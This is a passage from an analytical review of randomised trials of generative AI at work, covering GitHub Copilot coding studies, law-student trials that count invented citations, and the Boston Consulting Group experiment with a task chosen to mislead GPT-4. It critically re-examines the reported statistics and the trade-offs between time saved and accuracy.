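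People who finished took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with Intellisense, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Five people failed to finish with Copilot and two with Intellisense. That difference was not significant either, but it affects the comparison of times because the averages again leave out unfinished attempts. If every attempt that failed or ran over counts as 20 minutes, the average is about 11.5 minutes with either tool.

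Screen recordings showed that three of the five failures with Copilot began with incorrect code that the participant couldn't repair in time. One participant accepted a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text, to find the links. This was a poor method for the job, and the participant spent the session trying to fix it. Vaithilingam and colleagues also counted eight cases of over-reliance, or accepting AI output with less checking than its error rate warrants. One person said "I guess I will take its word" when accepting some code.

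The study was too small to contradict the larger trial. Its p-value implies an interval from roughly two and a half minutes slower with Copilot to four and a half minutes faster, which would be a saving of more than 40 percent. The study is mainly useful for showing how code completion can fail even on short, ordinary tasks. Copilot's wrong suggestions looked like useful starting points, and participants underestimated how long it would take to fix code they hadn't written.

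Nineteen of the 24 participants still preferred Copilot to Intellisense, although only ten felt more confident about its code. Their preference weakens one piece of supporting evidence in the Upwork trial, because people can be keen on a tool that saves them no time. Peng and colleagues asked participants the highest monthly price at which they would want to hear about Copilot's release. The average was $27.25 in the AI group and $16.91 in the control group, and the researchers took the gap as indirect evidence that Copilot had helped.

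### GitHub's 2024 study of code quality

Two years later, GitHub ran a randomised trial of code quality, and Peng helped with its design and statistics. GitHub recruited 243 programmers with at least five years' experience of Python and asked them to write part of a web server for restaurant reviews. It received 202 valid submissions, 104 from the Copilot group and 98 from the control group, and ran ten tests on each. Other participants then reviewed the code without knowing who had used Copilot. GitHub published no completion times, so the study cannot show whether people gained both speed and quality.

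GitHub reports that the AI group was 53.2 percent more likely to pass all ten tests. This difference is relative, so the pass rates could have been 15 percent with AI and 10 percent without, or 61 percent and 40 percent. It is still the most direct evidence in the three studies that Copilot could improve accuracy, because the analysis included everyone who made a valid submission, whether or not their code worked.

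Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot research claims code quality gains in addition to productivity* (2024) reported the original figure, 56 percent. GitHub later removed an invalid submission and revised its numbers. The effect became slightly smaller, but its p-value fell from 0.04 to below 0.01. The company's Japanese version, Bauer's *GitHub Copilotはコード品質を向上させるか？* (2024), still gives 0.04. Removing one submission would not normally lower the p-value that much while shrinking the effect, and GitHub doesn't explain the change.

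The reviewers found one "code error" per 18.2 lines in the AI group's programs and one per 16.0 lines in the control group's. GitHub defined these errors as poor style, such as unclear names, overlong lines or missing documentation, and excluded faults that stop a program from working, so the counts don't measure whether the programs worked. The average program had 4.63 errors with Copilot and 5.35 without, a difference of less than one error in about 85 lines. Reviewers also rated the Copilot code 2 to 4 percent higher for readability, reliability, maintainability and conciseness, and were 5 percent more likely to approve it. These gains are small, and a reviewer's impression that code looks maintainable is weaker evidence than watching someone try to change it.

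Computing's *Does GitHub’s Copilot AI really “improve code quality”?* describes a critique by the programmer Dan Cîmpianu. He argued that the task was repetitive and probably well covered in Copilot's training data, that the errors were mostly matters of style, and that using participants as reviewers invited bias. He also acknowledged his own bias against AI hype. His criticism of the task is fair and applies equally to the 2022 trial, but his concern about reviewers is weaker because they didn't know which programs came from Copilot users.

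GitHub's review numbers are inconsistent. It states that at least ten people reviewed each of the 202 programs, which would require at least 2,020 reviews. It counted 1,293, enough to give ten reviews to at most 129 programs. GitHub doesn't explain in the published description which programs received fewer than ten reviews, or whether the missing reviews were spread evenly between the two groups.

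GitHub suggests that other studies may have found no improvement in quality because their participants lacked the opportunity or incentive to work on it. That may be true, since the 2022 trial, for example, paid people only to finish quickly.

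## Legal drafting: three trials that count invented sources as well as minutes

Legal drafting is professional writing, like the tasks in Noy and Zhang's experiment. Lawyers support their arguments by citing statutes and earlier court decisions. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, but this mistake is unusually easy to identify because anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited decision exists. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a statement, source or citation that a model makes up and presents as real.

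Such mistakes also happen outside trials. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2025) mentions a New York lawyer who faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn) notes that the problem persists despite court orders and ethics courses. By July 2026, according to Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, a public database listed over 1,700 court decisions involving AI-invented material. That total can't give an error rate, because it includes only the inventions that courts noticed and nobody knows how many filings lawyers have written with AI. Researchers can calculate an error rate in a trial because they see every finished piece of work.

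Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, co-wrote all three studies, so they are not fully independent. The hallucination counts come from the second study.

### Four assignments with GPT-4

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first trial in the summer of 2023. They recruited 60 law students, replaced 22 who dropped out, and ended with 59. One group used GPT-4 to draft a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) and a contract between a homeowner and a house painter. The other used it to write a page of an employee handbook and a memo advising a client whether a product needed an allergy warning. The table shows the reported results, with grades on a scale where 3.0 is a B and 4.0 is an A.

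| Task | Minutes without and with GPT-4 | Time saved | Change in grade (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint | 161 and 122 | 24% | +0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) |
| Contract | 70 and 48 | 32% | +0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) |
| Handbook page | 37 and 29 | 21% | +0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) |
| Client memo | 244 and 216 | 12% | −0.07 (−0.34 to 0.18) |

All four time savings are statistically significant. The average of 22 percent gives each task equal weight, although the memo took over six times as long as the handbook page. The four tasks add up to 512 minutes without GPT-4 and 415 with it, a saving of 19 percent.

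Besides the difficulty of the task, two limits probably reduced the measured time saving on the memo. Students had to read four court decisions, but this version of GPT-4 accepted only two or three pages of text at a time, so they had to paste the decisions in piece by piece. They also had to stop after five hours. The control group averaged just over four hours, so some of its slower members probably ran out of time, which made the measured saving smaller than it would have been without the limit.

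Only the contract grades rose significantly, by about two-thirds of the step from B to B+. Grades on the memo, the hardest assignment, fell slightly. The confidence interval includes a drop of a full step, so the trial can't rule out that GPT-4 made the memos worse.

Choi and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 mainly helped weaker students on the two tasks where it was most useful. As in Noy and Zhang's experiment, people's grades on other tasks were a weaker predictor of their grade on a task when they used AI for it. Without GPT-4, students who scored one point higher on the contract scored 0.66 points higher on the complaint. With GPT-4, students who scored one point higher on the unaided tasks scored only 0.16 points higher on the complaint. For the contract, the figure fell from 0.56 to 0.19.

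This evidence is weaker than it looks. The students who used GPT-4 for the complaint and contract had done only the handbook page and the memo unaided, so the researchers had to judge their skill from those two grades, which hardly predicted each other. A one-point advantage on the memo went with 0.01 extra points on the handbook page, and a one-point advantage on the handbook page went with 0.29 extra points on the memo. The grades may have been poor measures of skill, and would then have predicted little about the complaint whether or not students used GPT-4. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed each task predicts the others equally well. GPT-4 saved fast and slow students roughly the same amount of time.

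The trial provides little evidence about invented sources because GPT-4 had few opportunities to invent one that mattered. The researchers supplied the legal rules for the complaint, the terms for the contract and the court decisions for the memo. Only the handbook page, on employees' right to take breaks to pump breast milk, required students to find the law themselves.

### Two remedies: retrieval and reasoning

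By 2024, developers had two ways to improve on a plain chatbot like the one in the first trial. One is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database for passages related to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then cite real documents instead of producing plausible citations from patterns in its training data. The user can usually open the cited source to check it.

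Retrieval reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it, because the search can miss the relevant decision and the model can misdescribe a decision that the search did find. Some companies still promised legal citations free of hallucinations. The 2024 version of *Hallucination-Free?* tested early tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, less often than GPT-4 but far more often than the companies had claimed.

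The other approach is to use a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. This should help with analysis, such as deciding how a rule applies to awkward facts or predicting what the other side will argue. It does less to prevent invented sources, because a model with no source to consult can still base its reasoning on a court decision that doesn't exist.

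### What o1-preview and Vincent AI changed

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a retrieval-based tool from the legal technology company vLex. In October 2024, 127 students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan each did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. The assignments were a client email, a memo for a partner, an analysis of a complaint, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to combine court cases and a letter about whether a ban on competing with a former employer was enforceable.

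The researchers registered the trial in the AEA RCT Registry as *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), but only in December, more than six weeks after it ended, so the registration can't show that they chose their measures before collecting the data. Students reported their own times. Graders who didn't know which tool a student had used scored each piece from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. The overall grade was the average of the five scores.

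The results below come from two articles about the working paper, LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

| Measure, compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time saved, on five of six tasks | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Rise in overall grade, on four of six tasks | 10–28% | 8–15% |
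| Clarity, organisation, professionalism | Better on several tasks | Better on several tasks |
| Analysis | Better on three tasks | No similar gain |
| Accuracy | Better on the complaint analysis only | No clear gain; worse on one task |

Both tools raised overall grades for the memo, the complaint analysis and the motion. Only o1-preview raised them for the letter, and only Vincent for the client email. Neither improved the non-disclosure agreement. This differs from the first trial, where the contract was the only task with a significant gain, so the two trials don't support a general rule about which legal documents benefit.

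Three of the five criteria (organisation, clarity and professionalism) concern presentation. If each of these gained a point and accuracy lost one, the overall grade would still rise by 0.4. The separate accuracy scores are therefore a better test of the review's claim of "few tradeoffs in accuracy". They mostly support a modest version of that claim, since neither tool consistently changed accuracy, but Vincent reduced it on one assignment. The one clear improvement in accuracy came with o1-preview, on a task where students analysed a single document that the researchers supplied.

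The trial can't isolate the effect of retrieval because Vincent ran on GPT-4o rather than o1-preview and also supplied ready-made prompts. Separating these effects would have required another group using GPT-4o without Vincent's additions.

According to Law360, Vincent had the larger maximum time saving and o1-preview the larger gains in quality, but students thought o1-preview helped more with speed and Vincent more with quality.

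### Why productivity rose by up to 140 percent

The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gives much larger figures for productivity, with gains of 34 to 140 percent for o1-preview and 38 to 115 percent for Vincent. In the published abstract, Schwarcz and colleagues give a range of 50 to 130 percent. These figures reflect quality as well as time, because the AEA RCT Registry entry defines productivity as the overall grade divided by the number of minutes. For example, a tool that cuts the time by 20 percent and raises the grade by 10 percent would raise productivity by about 38 percent (1.10 ÷ 0.80 = 1.375).

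Even so, the average times and grades can't produce a gain of 140 percent. With o1-preview, the largest time saving and the largest rise in grades were both 28 percent. If both had occurred on the same task, the gain would have been 78 percent (1.28 ÷ 0.72 = 1.78).

The most likely explanation is that the researchers calculated productivity for each student and then averaged the results, which gives very fast students a lot of influence. Suppose two students without AI each take 60 minutes and score 5. Two students with AI also score 5, but one takes 20 minutes and the other 70. Average time falls by 25 percent, and the pair with AI earn 33 percent more grade points per hour. But averaging each student's productivity gives a rise of 93 percent, because of the student who took 20 minutes.

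Careless work can also score well on this measure. The lowest possible grade is 1, so a worthless memo handed in after five minutes has a productivity of 0.2 points per minute, twice the 0.1 of an excellent memo that scores 6 after an hour. A law firm estimating how many hours AI might save would do better to use the range of 12 to 37 percent and look at the grades separately.

### Eighteen hallucinations

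The graders found 4 hallucinations in work done without AI, 3 with Vincent and 11 with o1-preview. If all 127 students handed in two assignments in each condition, there were 254 assignments per condition, or 1.6 hallucinations per hundred assignments without AI, 1.2 with Vincent and 4.3 with o1-preview.

Invented material also appeared in work done without AI. Students can misremember a fact or garble a citation, and some may have used a chatbot against the rules. Either way, the control group's count provides a baseline, which a test of the software alone can't.

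The numbers are too small for firm conclusions. If students produced hallucinations equally often with o1-preview and without AI, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would happen about 12 percent of the time. The true rate with o1-preview could be anywhere from slightly lower than without AI to about twelve times as high. These calculations treat each hallucination as independent, so the evidence is even weaker if several of the 11 came from one student.

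Vincent's result is just as uncertain. There were 3 hallucinations with Vincent and 4 without AI, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 90 percent lower with Vincent to more than four times as high. The published abstract's statement that Vincent "avoids introducing more hallucinations" is accurate for this sample but too strong as a general claim about the tool. Clio, which now sells Vincent, goes further, claiming that AI can "compress hours of work into minutes" without introducing new errors. The trial supports neither part of that claim, since the largest time saving was 37 percent and Vincent users did less accurate work on one assignment.

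That loss of accuracy also shows why counting invented sources isn't enough. A lawyer can cite a real decision for something the court never said, or overlook the decision that settles the question. Retrieval helps less with these mistakes, which take longer to find because someone has to read the source.

Taken at face value, the counts for o1-preview give a rough estimate of how much time each extra hallucination would have to waste to cancel the time AI saves. Seven extra hallucinations in 254 pieces is 2.8 per hundred. If AI saves 20 percent of a two-hour assignment, or 24 minutes, each extra hallucination would have to waste about 24 ÷ 0.028 = 860 minutes, or more than 14 hours. A supervisor who looks up every citation will usually catch an invented case in far less time. But checking takes time on every assignment, and the harm from a false citation that reaches a court can easily exceed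 14 hours of work. Clio mentions a penalty of $109,700 against one Oregon lawyer.

Schwarcz and colleagues state that two law firms and the two law schools funded the research, while the AI companies, OpenAI and vLex, provided only free access to their tools for students.

### Taking the AI away again

The third trial looked at a different danger, that lawyers who let AI read for them won't understand the law well enough to use it. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* in April 2026. In autumn 2025 they had about 100 Minnesota law students work for three hours on a single problem, about restrictions that stay attached to an object when its owner sells it. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes four stages:

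- **Synthesis.** Students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo setting out the legal rule. Half of them used Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.
- **Comprehension.** Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
- **Application.** Everyone had up to 60 minutes to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation. Nobody had AI, but students could consult their first memo.
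- **Revision.** Everyone had 20 minutes to improve the second memo with Gemini.

The AI group wrote better first memos and finished them sooner. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* reports a 50 to 70 percent improvement in quality, but gives no grading scale or figure for the time saved. The quality gain is therefore hard to compare with those in the other two trials.

One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short for the control group to absorb the material. A reply, apparently from one of the researchers, noted that the sources were only 12 pages long, with fewer than 5,000 words. At 200 words a minute, one careful reading takes 25 minutes and leaves 50 for rereading and writing. The limit was tight but not absurd, though a longer one might well have narrowed the gap.

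The AI group wrote better application memos than the control group after the AI was taken away, although the researchers had predicted it would do worse. In the American Arbitration Association interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says the advantage disappears when the analysis accounts for the quality of the first memo. He takes this to mean that AI helped students understand the rule and that they used that understanding in the application memo.

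Another possible explanation is that students could consult their first memos while writing the second, and the AI group's memos were better partly because Gemini had helped write them. A good first memo would help even a student who had learned nothing extra, and the advantage would disappear in the same way once the analysis allowed for the memo's quality. The closed-book questions test understanding more directly. Bednar and colleagues report that early AI use didn't reduce comprehension, which fits Contractor and Reyes's finding that AI access raised students' scores on a knowledge test. But six questions can reveal only fairly large differences, so the trial gives better evidence against serious short-term harm than for a lasting benefit.

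Schwarcz says the researchers also told the AI group to check Gemini's summary against the sources and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear. Students who pasted in the summary without doing this might have learned less.

### When revision made good memos worse

In the last stage, students with weaker memos improved them with Gemini, while those with stronger memos tended to make theirs slightly worse. Schwarcz speculates that tired students with only 20 minutes left accepted changes that blurred their meaning or added repetition. He says writers easily miss such changes because they already know what they meant.

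Some of the pattern may be regression to the mean. Every grade contains some luck, so the memos graded highest the first time will tend to score lower the second time, and the lowest will tend to score higher, even if nobody changes a word. If two gradings of the same memos correlated at 0.7, memos one standard deviation above average on the first would be, on average, only 0.7 standard deviations above on the second. A control group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the change was due to Gemini, but everyone used it at this stage.

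The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under severe time pressure. The advice is sensible, but they didn't test it, because every student revised at the end of the same three hours with the same time limit.

The results for strong students also differed between the two earlier trials. GPT-4 gave them little or no benefit in the first, while Schwarcz says o1-preview and Vincent helped everyone in the second, including strong students. He thinks that better models may explain the difference, but that revising a carefully written text in a hurry may be a separate problem.

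### Students and practising lawyers

All three trials used students at selective law schools, and in the first two the researchers trained them to use AI beforehand. Schwarcz considers upper-level students a good stand-in for lawyers in their first or second year. He expects senior lawyers to gain more, because they are better at judging whether a draft is sound, but he hasn't had the money to pay 100 of them to take part. Experienced lawyers might, however, save less time on routine documents they can already write quickly.

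The tools have changed too. GPT-4 users can now upload whole documents, which would remove one of the obstacles students faced in 2023, and newer legal tools combine retrieval with reasoning. The hallucination counts for o1-preview and Vincent are therefore weak evidence of how often lawyers using current tools would submit invented sources.

How people are paid may affect the time saved as much as the software does. Choi and colleagues told their students, who earned a flat fee, that the client wanted to keep costs down. Many lawyers charge by the hour, so they have less reason to finish early and may spend the time AI saves on more work for the same client.

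## Consultants using GPT-4 on a task chosen to mislead it

The legal trials used typical legal assignments. For a 2023 trial with the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues reported the trial in a working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), and published the final version under the same title in *Organization Science* (2026).

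The frontier in the title is the limit of what a model can do. The researchers call it jagged because two tasks can look equally hard to a person while the model does one well and fails at the other.

### Two problems and three conditions

The 758 participants were about 7 percent of BCG's consultants below management level. Of these, 385 planned a new shoe, a problem that suited GPT-4. The other 373 advised a clothing company on its brands, the problem meant to mislead it. Everyone first solved a similar problem without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training in writing good prompts, which used videos and documents. Of those offered GPT-4, 97.6 percent used it, so non-use barely diluted the results.

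Participants had more at stake than in most online experiments. Those who made an honest effort earned recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, except for the lowest-scoring 5 percent. Supervisors learned who scored in the top 20 percent. Three of the nine researchers worked for BCG, which collected the data and passed it on for analysis.

### Planning a shoe: faster work and higher grades

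The shoe problem had 18 questions, which included listing ten ideas for a neglected market, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. The control group reached the last question in an average of 83.7 minutes, the group with GPT-4 in 60.6, and the group with GPT-4 and training in 64.9. The two GPT-4 groups saved 28 and 22 percent of the time, which averages to the published figure of 25 percent.

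Everyone had to stay for the full 90 minutes, so people who worked faster with GPT-4 had more time left for the last question, an outline for a long article. The 25 percent therefore describes how fast they worked through the first 17 questions, not a reduction in working hours. It may be too low, because the control group's average time was so close to the limit that some of its slower members probably ran out of time. The control group answered 82 percent of the questions, and the two AI groups answered 91 and 93 percent.

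The gain in quality depends on who graded the work. The table gives each gain in points and as a percentage of the control group's average.

| Graders | Control average | Gain with GPT-4 | Gain with GPT-4 and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working paper: two per answer, from BCG or a business school | 4.10 | 1.56 (38%) | 1.75 (43%) |
| Published article: three business students per answer | 4.37 | 1.31 (30%) | 1.48 (34%) |
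| Published article: design students with footwear experience | 4.50 | 1.61 (36%) | 1.75 (39%) |
| Published article: GPT-4 | 7.10 | 1.22 (17%) | 1.35 (19%) |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues don't explain why their main figure fell from about 40 percent to 32 percent, but the likely reason is that the graders changed. The AI groups' average scores hardly changed between the two versions (5.66 and 5.68 with GPT-4 alone, 5.85 and 5.86 with GPT-4 plus training). The control group's average rose from 4.10 to 4.37, so the whole drop comes from the newer graders scoring work done without AI more generously. The size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is secure because all four sets of graders preferred the AI groups' answers.

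In the working paper, consultants in the lower half on the baseline problem scored 43 percent higher on the shoe problem with GPT-4 than they had on the baseline, and those in the upper half scored 17 percent higher. These figures compare consultants with their own earlier scores, not with the control group, so some of the difference between the two gains is probably regression to the mean, which would have occurred even without GPT-4. Across all participants, an extra point on the baseline was associated with only about 0.17 extra points on the shoe problem. The published article still reports that the lower half gained more, but its abstract no longer gives the two percentages.

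Many consultants submitted GPT-4's text nearly unchanged, as most participants did in Noy and Zhang's experiment. The researchers scored each answer's similarity to the nearest GPT-4 output, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The most common average score was about 0.87, which changing a few words can produce. Trained consultants copied more, and answers closer to GPT-4's text got better grades.

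The grades covered creativity, analysis, writing and persuasiveness. Nobody checked whether the answers' claims about the footwear market were true, so the shoe problem provides no error rate.

### Choosing a brand: faster work and more wrong answers

In the brand problem, which had a right answer, consultants wrote a 500-to-750-word note advising the head of a fictional clothing company which of its three brands (men's, women's or children's) to invest in to increase revenue. They had a spreadsheet of financial results and a file of interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion. The researchers adapted a case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews and revised it until GPT-4 got it wrong when given the instructions and both files. Consultants had up to 60 minutes. BCG staff marked each recommendation right or wrong.

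| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 37.7 minutes | 30.9 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Time saved | – | 18% | 30% |
| Coherence score (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

GPT-4 alone added 13.9 wrong answers per hundred notes (95 percent interval roughly 3 to 24), and GPT-4 with training added 24.5 (roughly 14 to 35). Both increases are statistically significant. The evidence that training increased errors is weaker, because a gap as large as the one between the two AI groups would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

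The 18 percent time saving with GPT-4 alone is also less certain than it looks, because it fell to 12 percent when the researchers adjusted for the time people took on the baseline problem and for some personal characteristics. The saving with GPT-4 plus training stayed at about 30 percent.

In the combined result, the share of correct answers fell by 19 percentage points, from 84.5 percent to about 65 percent. That makes a correct answer 23 percent less likely, not "19% less likely" as stated in the published abstract.

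A rough calculation gives the share of consultants GPT-4 misled. Suppose it always recommended the wrong brand, and consultants who didn't follow it were right as often as the control group. Then 16 percent of the GPT-4 group and 29 percent of the trained group followed its advice (1 − 0.706 ÷ 0.845 and 1 − 0.600 ÷ 0.845). If GPT-4 was sometimes right, a larger share of each group must have followed it. Most consultants in both groups still found the right answer.

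### How wrong notes earned better scores

Business students and BCG consultants who hadn't taken part scored how clear, persuasive and coherent each note was. Nobody told them which brand was right, so they could only have noticed a mistake by working through the spreadsheet and the interviews themselves.

GPT-4 improved the scores of wrong notes as well as right ones. In the control group, right notes averaged 5.95 and wrong ones 5.33. Wrong notes written with GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong notes written without it, which puts them at around 7. That is above the average for right notes written without GPT-4, so a manager who judged the notes by their presentation would often have picked wrong ones. The estimate is imprecise because only 20 people in the control group got the answer wrong, and the people who got it wrong with GPT-4 may differ from those who got it wrong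 alone.

The working paper calls this score "recommendation quality", which could easily suggest that GPT-4 improved the advice. The published article uses a better name, "subjective coherence quality". The review's phrase "few tradeoffs in accuracy or coherence" groups the two together, but here coherence rose and accuracy fell. The review was summarising simple tasks, though, and this task was harder than those in its four sources.

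### What a wrong answer can cost before the time saving disappears

Trained consultants using GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per note but made 0.245 extra errors per note. GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if correcting an error took less than 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes. Lijo did this calculation for consultants using GPT-4 without training and got about 49 minutes. The adjusted estimates give about 46 minutes with training and 32 without.

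These figures have wide margins of error. If the errors in the time and accuracy estimates are independent, the 47 minutes could be anywhere from about 27 to 81. Even 81 minutes is small compared with what a bad business decision usually costs.

In a low-stakes case, a wrong note only has to be rewritten. Doing that without AI takes 37.7 minutes, so the extra errors add an average of 0.245 × 37.7 = 9.2 minutes per note. That leaves 2.3 of the 11.5 minutes saved, which is too little time to check a note against the interviews. GPT-4 would save time overall only if wrong answers could be spotted with almost no effort, for example because the note was meant to start a discussion among people who knew the brands well.

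In high-stakes work, the time saved matters little compared with the extra errors. If each wrong recommendation wasted one eight-hour day, the extra errors would waste about 118 minutes per note, ten times what GPT-4 saved. A client that invested in the wrong brand would lose far more than a day. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept this trade-off.

GPT-4 helped with the writing and harmed the analysis, so one approach is to work out the answer first and use the model only for the note. The researchers found that some of the consultants who got the right answer with GPT-4 divided the work in a similar way, giving the model the parts it did well, while others went back and forth with it throughout. The working paper doesn't compare the results of the two approaches, and no group had instructions to separate analysis from writing, so the trial can't show how much accuracy doing so would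 restore.

### Over-reliance or little reason to check

Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the errors to over-reliance on GPT-4. The consultants had everything they needed to solve the problem and could have matched the control group by ignoring GPT-4, but they finished sooner and were wrong more often. The working paper also reports that those who did badly with AI tended to adopt its output without questioning it.

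The training results fit this explanation too, since the trained group was the fastest and the least accurate. Training also led people to copy more on the shoe problem. The researchers suggest that trained consultants may have written better prompts and so got text worth keeping, or that training may have made them trust the model more. Better prompts would explain the shoe results but not a fall in accuracy on the brand problem. However, the researchers measured copying on the shoe problem, which different consultants worked on, so that measure can't show whether the people who chose the wrong brand had copied their answer.

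The consultants may instead have known that GPT-4 could be wrong and decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. A mistake would not have harmed a real client. They were also unlikely to lose their bonus recognition over one, because 28 percent of all the notes were wrong and only the bottom 5 percent of participants lost it. The control group had the same incentives and did better, but people working without AI had to study the material to produce any answer. Consultants with GPT-4 could get a plausible answer first and then decide whether to study the material.

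Lijo points out that the published data cannot distinguish these explanations. In his model of checking, people check less both when they trust a tool too much and when errors have little consequence for them. A new experiment could separate the two by varying the penalty for a wrong answer, or by telling some participants how often GPT-4 fails at the task. If low stakes were the reason, consultants advising a real client would check more and make fewer mistakes, but higher stakes would help less if they trusted GPT-4 too much.

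### Highlighting doubtful figures

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence on this question from an experiment on shopping decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 90 people in the United States to use either an ordinary search engine with links or a tool running GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. Participants had to choose delivery vehicles by finding which car in each of five pairs had more cargo space relative to its length.

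Everyone got the same last pair, which included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers chose this car because GPT-3.5 tended to confuse its cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down, and so ranked the roomier car last.

People with the AI tool finished sooner and made fewer but more complex searches. Their choices were about as accurate as the other group's when the model's information was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Most people had probably seen the tool give useful answers to the earlier questions before it failed. This resembles everyday use more than the BCG trial did, where each consultant worked on only one kind of problem. However, the failure always came last, so tiredness may have contributed, and participants earned $4 whether or not they chose correctly.

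In a second experiment, the researchers gave some participants a version of the AI tool that used colours to mark lower-confidence information. These participants spotted wrong information much more often and made better decisions. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues report in the version published in 2025, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, that the highlighting did not affect the other outcomes they measured.

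Highlighting made checking easier by showing people where to look, but it didn't give them more to lose from a mistake, so low stakes can't be the whole reason they had missed the errors. Some may have been willing to check one doubtful number but not every number.

The same highlighting would probably have helped the consultants less. A wrong cargo figure appears in the text, where a program can highlight it and a reader can look it up. On the brand problem, every figure in a note could be correct and the recommendation still wrong because the writer had overlooked what the interviews revealed, and highlighting can't mark a missing fact. It also works only if the model's confidence is lower for wrong statements than for right ones, which isn't always the case.

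### How common such tasks are, and what newer models change

A task chosen because the model fails at it can show what happens when the model fails, but not how often it fails. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call their reliance on a single such task "an inherent limitation". In the working paper, they write that it was difficult to find a task that consultants would reliably do better than GPT-4, which suggests such tasks were not widespread even in 2023.

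The break-even error cost depends heavily on how common such problems are. Suppose one note in 20 resembles the brand problem, AI adds no errors to the other 19, and it saves 11.5 minutes per note. The extra error rate is then 0.05 × 0.245, or about 1.2 per hundred notes, and the break-even cost rises from 47 minutes to nearly 16 hours. GPT-4 would then be worth using for many kinds of work. But the researchers measured correctness only on the problem they designed to mislead GPT-4, so the trial doesn't show whether AI adds errors elsewhere.

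Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that over 70 percent of experimental studies use simple, well-defined tasks. Those studies probably underestimate how often AI misleads professionals. Relying only on the brand problem would greatly exaggerate it, because that task was chosen to mislead GPT-4.

Current models are far better than the GPT-4 of April 2023, and many may solve the brand problem. If a model were right 95 percent of the time, consultants who pasted in its answer would beat the control group's 84.5 percent and save time. The 47-minute figure and the advice against using the model for the analysis would then no longer apply.

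A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones wouldn't be easier to see. People would have good reason to check less often, so a larger share of the mistakes could go unnoticed. The total number of wrong answers could rise or fall, depending on how much less often the model fails and how much less people check.

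## Trials inside companies: coding assistants and office software

A company can choose at random which employees get an AI tool, but it can rarely make them use it. It also cannot easily give them all the same task, as researchers did with BCG's consultants, because ordinary work differs from person to person and week to week. Most workplace trials therefore count finished work or use activity logs instead of timing a common task.

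### Three companies and one average

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three trials of GitHub Copilot, which at the time offered code completion. The participants were 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, the consulting and IT services firm Accenture, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer among the 100 largest American companies.

Programmers who used Copilot completed an estimated 26.08 percent more tasks a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from 5.9 to 46.3 percent (26.08 ± 1.96 × 10.3). Copilot probably raised output, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

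The researchers counted each pull request as a task. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review and add to the shared project. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Unnamed manufacturer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programmers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Trial period | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | July – Dec 2023 | Sept – Oct 2023 |
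| Who got access | A random half | A random 61% | Everyone, in random order over six weeks |
| Encouragement | Emails | Email, training, managers' encouragement | None |
| Pull requests per week before the trial | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Change among Copilot users | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| 95% interval | 2 to 53% | −19 to 55% | −30 to 138% |
| Weight in the combined estimate | 64% | 30% | 6% |

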